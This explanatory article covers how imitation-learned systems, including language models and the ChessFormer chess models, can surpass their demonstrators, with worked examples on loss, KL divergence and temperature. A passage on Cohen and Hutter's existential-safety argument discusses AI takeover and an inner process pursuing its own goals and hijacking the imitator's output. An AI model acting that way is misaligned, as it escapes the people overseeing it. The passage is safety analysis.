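# How AI systems trained to imitate people come to outperform them

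## What it means to imitate, to exceed and to stay bounded

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines its task as approximating the behavior of one or more proficient agents from data about what those agents did. A demonstrator is a person or simulated expert whose recorded behavior serves as the training data. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, or each next word, in each situation. A policy trained only to match the demonstrators' behavior is an imitation policy. Developers have built self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs this way, and large language models start out as imitations of human writing.

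Such a system can outperform its demonstrators even though it learns only from them. Whether it does depends on the training objective and on what people do with the policy afterwards.

### Copying as prediction

The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem: given the situation, predict the demonstrator's action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the usual set-up for a robot. A person steers it by keyboard or joystick while a computer logs each state together with the action the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters θ until the M logged actions are as probable as the policy can make them:

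$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ the action taken in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ the probability that the policy gives to that action. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. Its logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum without changing which policy is best.

Suppose a driver comes to the same junction ten times and turns left eight times and right twice. A policy that gives each turn a 50% probability has an average loss of 0.69. At 80% left, the loss falls to 0.50, the lowest possible. At 99% left, it rises to 0.93, because the policy gives right turns a probability of only 1% and each of the two has a loss of 4.6. The policy with the lowest loss therefore turns left 80% of the time, as the driver did, whether or not left is the better turn.

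Next-word prediction is the same method applied to text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word (strictly a token, which may be only a piece of a word). Taking the action appends the word to the situation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, accordingly treat it as a special case of behavioral cloning, in which training picks the policy that maximizes

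$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln \pi\big(a_h^i \mid x^i, a_{1:h-1}^i\big)$$

over n recorded passages of H words each, where $x^i$ is the context that a passage continues. The inner sum is there because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model gives the first word 0.5 and the second word, after the first, 0.2, it gives the pair 0.1. A language model with no training beyond this is a base model. It differs from the cloned driver in having a great many demonstrators. As Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, such a model does not learn to mimic a person at all; it learns to mimic a group of people with different abilities and biases.

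Neither formula includes a measure of success. That requires a reward, a number that scores an action or an outcome, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the distance a robot walks. A policy's expected reward is the average total it collects when it acts by itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the aim of imitation learning as performing close to the demonstrator on a reward the learner never observes. Many rewards used in practice are proxy rewards, which only approximate what people want. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes scores that come from human prejudgement, such as an expert's opinion of a piece of health advice, from grounded rewards that measure consequences, such as the user's resting heart rate some time later.

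Reinforcement learning uses the reward to train the policy by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a reward, training makes the better-scoring actions more probable, and the cycle repeats. If a left turn at the junction earns 1 and a right turn 0, reinforcement learning pushes the probability of turning left from 80% towards 100%, whereas cloning would keep it at 80%. Because the training data now come from the policy's own attempts, it can discover actions that no demonstrator ever tried. Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts, often thousands or millions of steps according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, which is largely why developers like to start from demonstrations.

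### The ceiling claim

A common view in the field is that an imitator should do no better than the demonstrator it copies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that the learner is, by design, not generally meant to outperform the expert, though they list exceptions. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) attributes this to the methods, most of which either mimic the demonstrator directly or infer a reward under which the demonstrator already looks near-optimal. Silver and Sutton go further, arguing that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks".

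The most defensible version is narrower: a perfect copy of the demonstrators performs as they do. Put like that it is almost a tautology, but it also survives small imperfections in the copy. Rohatgi and colleagues give the relevant inequality. For any reward r between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - D_H$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the copy, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator, and $D_H$ the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie that is zero when they coincide. They use it as a floor, to show that a good copy cannot do much worse than the demonstrator. But it holds for any such r, so one can apply it to failure (1 − r) instead of success, and then it becomes a ceiling: the copy cannot do much better either.

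The distance $D_H$ shrinks with more data. With a million candidate policies, including the demonstrator's own, 10,000 recorded episodes bring it below about 0.06 with 99% confidence. If the demonstrator succeeds 60% of the time, the copy then succeeds between 54% and 66% of the time. More data narrow that range from both sides, so better imitation, in this strict sense, removes the chance of surpassing the demonstrator along with the risk of falling short.

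The ceiling is real, but it applies only when its assumptions hold, and one of them is exact copying. The guarantee on the distance between model and demonstrator requires that the model be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, which a model of limited size trained on all the text of the internet plainly cannot do. Inexact copies mostly do worse. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no model in the class matches the demonstrator, the squared distance for next-word prediction can grow in proportion to the length of the text, even though a better model in the same class would have kept it small. But an imperfect copy can also leave out the demonstrators' mistakes.

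The claim also assumes that the system samples its actions with exactly the probabilities it has learned. Developers can instead make it always choose the most probable action. The cloned driver, which has learned to turn left 80% of the time, would then turn left every time. With no further training, its success rate would rise from 80% to 100% if left is correct, but fall from 20% to zero if right is correct. The change therefore helps only where the demonstrators are right more often than wrong.

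The situations must also match those in the data, and they tend to stop matching once the system acts on its own. A small error takes the system into a situation the demonstrators seldom faced, where it has little data to guide it and errs again. A car trained by cloning drifts off the road in this way. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite a classic worst-case bound from earlier work, in which an error rate of ε per action in the demonstrator's situations can grow to as much as T²ε over an episode of T actions. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 20 actions, that is already 0.4. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid this growth if the model is able to represent the demonstrator and the total reward has a fixed range. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they found that the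 gap to the demonstrator did not widen as the task got longer. The ceiling claim does not cover unfamiliar situations, where a system may do worse or better than the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that where the demonstrator is a slow algorithm, a learned copy can handle problems far larger than the algorithm could manage in practice.

Finally, the system must have no training signal other than the demonstrations. A reward, or even a ranking of the demonstrations from worse to better, gives the system information that the demonstrations alone do not contain. How much this helps depends on where the signal comes from. Silver and Sutton argue that a reward based on human prejudgement usually imposes its own ceiling, because the system cannot discover strategies that the human rater does not appreciate.

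### Better than whom, and in what way

"Better than the demonstrators" can mean several things when there is more than one demonstrator. Suppose three experts sit the same 100-question exam and score 70, 60 and 50, for an average of 60. An exact copy of the three, answering as each of them a third of the time, would also score 60 on average. Beating that average is a modest achievement, since the top expert already does it. Researchers usually use the best individual's score as the standard, which here is 70. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define success as a higher average reward than each individual demonstrator on a chosen set of test situations. They prove that an exact copy of the mixture cannot meet this standard when all the demonstrators face the same situations equally often.

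A harder standard is the score of the three experts working together. If at least one of them knows the answer to 90 of the questions, and the group can tell who that is, the team scores 90. A system that scores 80 has then outperformed each expert it learned from, but not the team. Researchers seldom measure this baseline, partly because the result depends on how well people cooperate and how much time they have.

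The choice of test matters just as much. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. It easily beats any one contributor to its training data on a quiz that covers all three subjects, but on a quiz about law alone, it has to beat the contributors who are lawyers.

Abreu and colleagues classify the ways a system can surpass every individual it imitates by what each way requires of the training data. In what they call skill denoising, the system makes fewer errors than its demonstrators. This works when the demonstrators all deal with the same questions and make different, independent errors, so that the right answer is the most common one. It does not correct a misconception that the demonstrators share, however many people the data include. In skill selection, the system has a wider range than any demonstrator. This works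 when people mostly write about what they know, so that legal questions, for example, appear in the data chiefly alongside lawyers' answers. The system does not need to be better than the lawyers at any legal task.

The remaining kind of gain, skill generalization, is an ability that no demonstrator had. The formal test uses inputs that never occurred in training and requires the system to combine knowledge that no single person had in full. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who reason jointly about whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. Neither could settle the question alone, but together they could, so even a new ability in this sense may be within reach of the demonstrators as a team. Silver and Sutton have something more demanding in mind. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical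 events by spirits, and that no pooling of opinions from that period would have given it Newton's laws. They argue that it would have to test its assumptions against the world to arrive at those laws.

### Measuring the distance from the imitation policy

When further training or a different way of sampling turns an imitation policy into a new policy, one can ask how far the new policy has moved. The density ratio answers for a single output: it is the number of times more probable that output is under the new policy than under the imitation policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses all the ratios into one number. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

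$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

with $\pi$ the new policy and $\pi_0$ the imitation policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In a simple example, two policies can each give only an ordinary answer or an odd one. The imitation policy gives the ordinary answer 99% of the time and the odd one 1%, while the new policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The density ratio is 0.91 for the ordinary answer and 10 for the odd one. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 0.91 + 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.14 nats. In a second example, the odd answer has a one-in-a-billion probability under the imitation policy and a 1% probability under the new policy.

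| Odd answer under the imitation policy | Under the new policy | Density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.14 nats |
| one in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 nats |

The two KL divergences are nearly equal, although the second policy regularly does something that the imitation policy would practically never do. The KL divergence can hide this because it is an average, in which the rare output counts only in proportion to how often the new policy produces it. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out, for pretrained models, that the KL divergence is only the mean of the log density ratio, and that the ratio's full distribution carries more information, especially about its extremes. The paper also proves that the share of outputs with a density ratio of N or more is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1). For 0.15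 nats and a ratio of ten million, this limit is 1%, which the second policy in the table nearly reaches.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. With the new policy first, as above, the divergence is infinite if the new policy can produce an output to which the imitation policy gives zero probability, but it rises only slightly if the new policy drops something the imitation policy does. Cross-entropy training uses the opposite order. Its loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the copy, which rises steeply when the copy misses things the demonstrator does and only slightly when it adds things the demonstrator never does. Putting 1% of the copy's probability on such additions raises the loss by only 0.01 nats.

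### A limit on skill and a limit on conduct

A performance ceiling limits how well a system scores, while a bound on rare behavior limits how often it does things that its demonstrators would rarely or never do. People easily confuse the two because an exact copy has both, but a copy that is inexact or sampled differently can have one without the other.

The driver who always takes the most probable turn outperforms the demonstrator, succeeding 100% of the time instead of 80%. Its behavior has hardly changed, because it makes only the turn that the demonstrator usually made, at a density ratio of 1.25. The ratios multiply over a route, so 20 such turns in a row are 87 times as probable as under the demonstrator, and a bound that looks tight for single actions can be loose for long sequences. A clumsy copy that drives into a ditch is the opposite case, because it performs worse than its demonstrators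 and does something they never did.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the second limit deserves separate attention because people should worry much less when an event's chance rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from one in a billion to 1%. In a world largely run by humans, people keep truly devastating events very unlikely, so if an event is extremely rare, there may have been a good reason to avoid it. An average score can completely miss an increase in the chance of such an event.

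They then construct an imitator with such a bound. It keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator that fit the record so far, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision back to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. In a toy simulation of a travel agency, the imitator recommended restaurants to clients who would quit if the suggestions clearly did not suit them. It handed the decision back about 490 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Their theorem limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The limit is weak because it falls far more slowly than the event's probability under the demonstrator. The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be among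 the candidate models, which they concede is unrealistic in many settings.

An informal version of the idea has more influence in debates about AI risk. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. The argument would hold even if the system were more skilled than any of its demonstrators, for example at proving theorems. But it requires the system to copy people faithfully even in the rarest cases, where a low cross-entropy loss gives the weakest guarantee. Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut challenge this requirement, on the grounds that some process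 inside the imitator might pursue its own goals and take over its output. Even a perfect bound on rare behavior would not prevent common harms, which a faithful copy would cause as often as its demonstrators do.

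## Predicting human text can be harder than writing it

A base model learns to predict each word of human text from the words before it. This can be harder than writing the text, because any word the writer picks counts as human text, while the model has to work out which word the writer picked. The writers' skill therefore sets no obvious limit on how well a model can predict, and in one direct test even small language models did better than human readers.

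### The next-word guessing game

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared how well people and models predict text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In the first of two experiments, 60 people saw the start of a passage and guessed what followed one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every person. Practice did not seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

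Accuracy ignores most of what a model learns, because training scores the whole set of probabilities and not just the top guess. The second experiment therefore estimated people's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 people compared two at a time. One was the true next token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players stated how likely each was to be the real one, on an 11-step scale from 1% to 99%. Ratios like these are enough to recover a probability:

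$$h(y \mid c) = \Big(\sum_x \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $h(y \mid c)$ is the probability people give to the true token y after the context c, and the sum runs over every token x. Suppose only three words could come next, and people judge the true one to be twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the true word has a probability of 1/1.75, or about 57%. In practice, the researchers estimated the sum from about ten sampled alternatives per passage.

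Over 1,640 comparisons, people did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is less reliable than the one for accuracy, because the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind and penalizes people who express their confidence poorly. Some players also found the scoring rule hard to understand.

One weakness of the accuracy result is that many tokens are fragments of words, which models process constantly and people never do. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total, the gap between models and people narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had held people back or because the filter had removed rare names, which models know better. A reader of an earlier write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, objected that Go programs were called "superhuman" for beating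 the best players from a large population, who had trained for years, whereas nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens.

Later work mostly supports the finding that models predict text better than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) draws on studies of reading speed. People read predictable words faster, and for a long time the models that predicted text best also matched reading times best. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because newer models can predict many words that readers cannot. Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times what a child hears by the age of 12, so it can finish "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" when many readers cannot. Models also have access to every earlier word of the text, so when a passage repeats, they predict the second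 copy with near certainty, unlike people.

Two measurements from 2026 are less clear-cut. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) repeated Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, in which people guess each character of a text until they get it right. The number of guesses puts human performance between 0.60 and 1.20 bits per character, where lower is better. The best model scored about 0.72 on the same news sentences, all newer than its training data. That is within the human range, but the range excludes the worst 65% of sessions, and including them raises its upper end to 1.83. *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models* (Quach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of advanced models was close to that of people. The size of the models' lead therefore seems to depend a good deal on the text, the people guessing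 and the measure.

### Why the writer has the easier job

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) makes the best-known argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it. One of its examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors.

A person can write the line "8051 = 83 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A predictor that has seen only "8051 =" must find 83, which takes 23 divisions if it tries the primes in order. With 300-digit primes, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but trying the primes in order would take around 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Faster methods exist, though much of the internet's encryption relies on factoring such numbers remaining impractical.

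If a predictor can only narrow the smaller factor down to the 24 primes below 90, and treats them as equally likely, its training loss on that factor is ln 24, or about 3.2. A predictor that can factor has a loss of zero. Training therefore rewards factoring, even though the page's author never factored anything. If the page had put the factors first, the predictor would only have to multiply, as the author did.

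Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so a page that gives the code before the text is easy to write and nearly impossible to predict. Scientific papers are a less artificial example. Researchers write the results section after running the experiment, whereas a predictor has to infer the results from the methods alone. People also make errors without trying, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires understanding how that person goes wrong.

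Nardo (2022) also notes, in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, that text records the world as well as the people who type it. The internet contains many games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person may have posted these games, but predicting their moves well requires chess at Stockfish's level. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) retells an example by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which doctors write up cases of a disease they do not understand. The doctors note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. They can write this down without a theory of the disease, but predicting the fever from the cough and the bats over many cases eventually requires one.

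### From incentive to ability

Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit objected that the two tasks can't be compared until someone specifies how well each must be done. People also make predictions, such as what they are about to see, and nobody does this perfectly. Predicting nearly every word on the internet is harder than predicting one's own visual input well enough to get by, but that comparison holds the two tasks to different standards. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Kulveit's objection does not refute that claim, which is equally true of chess and of calculating digits of pi.

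However, rewarding an ability does not guarantee that a model acquires it. If one token in a million is a prime factor of the kind above, perfect factoring would lower the average loss by only about 0.000003, and almost anything else the network could learn would help more. The network also has limited computation for each token, while a human author may have spent days on the passage. Nardo concedes that training may not produce superhuman chess play, and claims only that human authorship of the text does not rule it out.

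We need experiments to find out whether real models draw more from a text than people can. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested how well a model and people could identify who wrote anonymized scientific papers. The model's first choice was right 42% of the time, against 11% for people. Scientists who submit anonymous papers are trying to hide who they are, so the model was picking up clues they had left unintentionally.

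Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction of research results in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They built a benchmark, BrainBench, from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, they wrote a second version that changed the findings, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases", but kept the background and methods. Models and experts had to pick the real abstract from each pair. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item reached only 66.2%.

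Memorization does not seem to explain the gap. The standard checks found no sign of it, and a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the experts. The models must also have used the background and methods, rather than just spotting slightly unnatural wording in the altered version, because their accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences that differed. Even so, choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting what an experiment will find.

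The lead shrinks on more open questions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and experts on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology that were too recent for the models to have read about. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts about 20%. The experts were far better at judging which outcomes were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they said they were.

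Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. Newer models can also predict the results of machine-learning experiments to some extent. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five of them how much a proposed change would alter a program's score (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026). The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes. The study compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they predict better than human researchers.

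### Latent and displayed ability

A system can be superhuman at predicting text without writing superhuman text. Given the first half of a schoolchild's essay, a perfect predictor would continue with what a schoolchild would probably write, mistakes included. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character well. She has to work out which errors the character would make, but the audience sees only the errors. Her own ability is latent, meaning that she has it but does not display it in the performance.

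The way researchers question a model can also hide its ability. In BrainBench, Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity of both abstracts and counted the lower one as the model's choice, instead of asking the model to choose. They warn that asking in ordinary language may give less reliable judgments, and they found that base models did better than versions of the same models tuned for chat. The models were also right more often when the gap between the two perplexities was larger, whereas the confidence that models reported in SciPredict did not track their accuracy. The method of questioning could explain the different results, but the tests differ in too many other ways to prove it.

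*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that frontier models of the time did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two research ideas. It likewise attributes this to poor elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out an ability the models have. The result can't confirm this explanation, because a model without the ability would score the same.

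One way to bring out latent ability is to choose the text that the model continues. This is called conditioning. A good predictor implicitly weighs up what kind of source s could have produced the prompt x, and continues accordingly:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid s, x)$$

To get strong chess moves from a model, Nardo suggests giving it a heading saying that the game is between two Stockfish engines. The model then assigns nearly all the probability to a source that plays superbly. This can work because the training data contain such games.

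It works much less well when nothing in the data has the desired quality. A comment under Nardo's post gave the example of a prompt announcing an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time. Suppose that one page in 10,000 with such a heading would contain a real proof, and that cranks and jokers wrote the rest. A perfect predictor would produce a bad proof 9,999 times out of 10,000, even if it could produce a good one. Adding details that are 100 times as common on genuine pages, such as the name of a leading journal, would raise the chance of a real proof to only about 1%. The same details may also suggest a novel, or a proof by some future AI system. If an AI is the most plausible author, a good predictor will imitate that AI, and we can infer little about its behavior from the habits of human writers.

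Conditioning also weakens any bound on rare behavior. Ransom notes make up a tiny share of all text, but a model given the first half of one will probably write the second half. The policy has not changed, so every density ratio is still 1, but the user has put the model in a situation that few of its demonstrators were ever in.

### Learning after training ends

People keep learning for decades, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Some critics argue that imitation cannot, in practice, teach a fixed network to learn continually as people do. They give the example of a program that learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps by adjusting its own weights. Suppose developers train a second network to predict the program's moves from a record of the whole process, then freeze its weights. The second network may well play like the program at any stage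 in the record, but to keep improving as the program did, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Similarly, a model might imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, or at least not well enough to continue into a field its training data do not cover.

The critics accept that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but they doubt that real networks can. In their thought experiment, a model's training data contains no linear algebra, but its context, the text it can consult while it writes, includes several textbooks on the subject. The critics expect the model to fail at hard problems that the books do not answer. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A network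 has a fixed number of layers in which to work through such a chain, and it starts again from the first layer at every token.

The main reply is that a model can write notes. Each token it writes becomes input for the next step, so writing long notes lets it perform far more steps in sequence than the network has layers. A model could explain matrices to itself in whatever terms it handles best, then build on that explanation, and a long enough context could hold a great many such notes. Critics answer that the same fixed weights must still interpret the notes each time, just as they must interpret a textbook. Defenders admit that current models do this badly and may need reinforcement learning to do it well, in which case the skill would no longer come from imitation alone. They add that a model trained on most of what people have written may seldom need a wholly new set of concepts.

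Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. If the critics are right, fixed networks do have a performance ceiling, but it doesn't come from the people they imitate, who learn new subjects all the time.

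## A chess model that outplays every player in its training data

Chess ratings put a model and the players it imitates on the same scale, so they are easy to compare. On Lichess, a free chess website, a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives a mean rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

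Maia is a set of nine chess programs that each predict the moves of people at one skill level. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that every Maia plays better than the people it learned from. The weakest learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and reached a rating of about 1500. They compared playing against it to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues name this work as the main inspiration for a more controlled test, which they called ChessFormer.

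### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, with 50 million parameters each. They drew the data from about a billion Lichess games from 2023, but trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating. The limit was 1000 for ChessFormer 1000, 1300 for ChessFormer 1300, and 1500 for ChessFormer 1500.

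The models read each game as a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learned to predict the next character. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The text included the result of the game, but nothing in training rewarded a model for winning.

To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against Stockfish at each of three reduced strengths. They had already measured those strengths on Lichess, at about 1550, 1840 and 2140, by matching Stockfish against three of the Maias. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

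The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, it samples each output with the probability it has learned, and near zero it almost always picks the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data, but they lost this advantage at a temperature of 1. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players in its data at any temperature.

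ChessFormer 1000 plays much better than the players it learned from. A later passage of the paper puts its rating nearer 1450, and under the standard Elo formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93%. The model learned only from players in roughly the bottom 5% on Lichess, yet it played almost as well as the average member.

The exact ratings are somewhat uncertain. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers rate chess language models in *Mixture of Masters* and concluded that nobody can fairly compare the ratings across papers or with those on Lichess. The Stockfish developers' own estimates for the weakest and strongest of the three levels differ from those of Zhang and colleagues by 60 to 85 points. An error that large could not explain a 450-point lead, but it would account for a good part of ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200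 points.

### Why an average cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms every one of its demonstrators. Suppose there are k demonstrators with policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and the model learns a policy $\hat f$. A reward r(x, y) scores each move y in each position x, and R(f) is the average reward that policy f earns over a chosen set of test positions. Transcendence then means

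$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

The proof that a perfect copy can't achieve this, if every demonstrator contributes equally to the data in every position, is short. Such a copy gives each move the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A policy's expected reward in a position is the sum, over all moves, of each move's probability times its reward. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards as well, in each position and so over the whole test:

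$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

The last step holds because an average is never larger than its largest member. This is why a copy of the three exam-takers scored only 60, although the best of them scored 70. The proof doesn't apply when people contribute more data on the subjects they know best, as specialists usually do.

### Why the most common move can

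Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities after training. The usual method raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales them to add up to one:

$$f_T(y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives the best move in some position a probability of 0.4 and each of three mistakes a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives 0.0256 for the best move and 0.0016 for each mistake. The best move is now 16 times as likely as each mistake, up from twice as likely. Dividing by the total of 0.0304 so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the best move a probability of 84%.

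As the temperature approaches zero, the most common move gets all the probability. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the demonstrators, although the winning move needs only more support than any other move, not more than half. The winning move can be one that no demonstrator chooses most often. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time and make one particular mistake the other 60%, with a different mistake for each player. On average, the best move gets 40% and each mistake gets 30%. The vote therefore always selects the best move, although neither player would ever play it if they always made their own most frequent choice.

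The same procedure makes play worse when the demonstrators share a mistake. Suppose the best move still has a probability of 0.4, but a tempting error has 0.45 and another error has 0.15. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives the best move 38% and the tempting error 61%. At a temperature near zero, the model makes the tempting error almost every time.

| Probabilities in the data | Best move at temperature 1 | At 0.25 | Near 0 |
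|---|---|---|---|
| Best move 0.40, three errors at 0.20 each | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| Best move 0.40, shared error 0.45, another error 0.15 | 40% | 38% | 0% |

A majority vote can err more often than the average voter, but the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it never errs more than twice as often. A wrong move can win only if at least half of the votes in that position are for wrong moves, which can't happen often if the voters are seldom wrong. If the average player errs in 10% of positions, the vote errs in at most 20%.

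Adding voters helps much less when their errors are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of N voters who are right, when each is right with probability p and any two have a correlation of ρ:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

With no correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, so if voters are right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 voters are only as reliable as about nine independent ones, and a million only as reliable as about ten.

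### Where ChessFormer gains and where it stops

Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder at different moments, the vote should help most in the few positions where a blunder is likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 games in which ChessFormer 1000 played the weakest of the three Stockfish levels at near-zero temperature. For every move it made, they also sampled 100 moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used full-strength Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

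Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's top move in 30% of positions, up from 23%. An average gain of two percentage points per move can matter because the model made about 38 moves per game, and a few good moves at the right time can decide a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a paper on cheating, cites earlier findings that occasional, well-timed help from a computer has a disproportionate effect on results.

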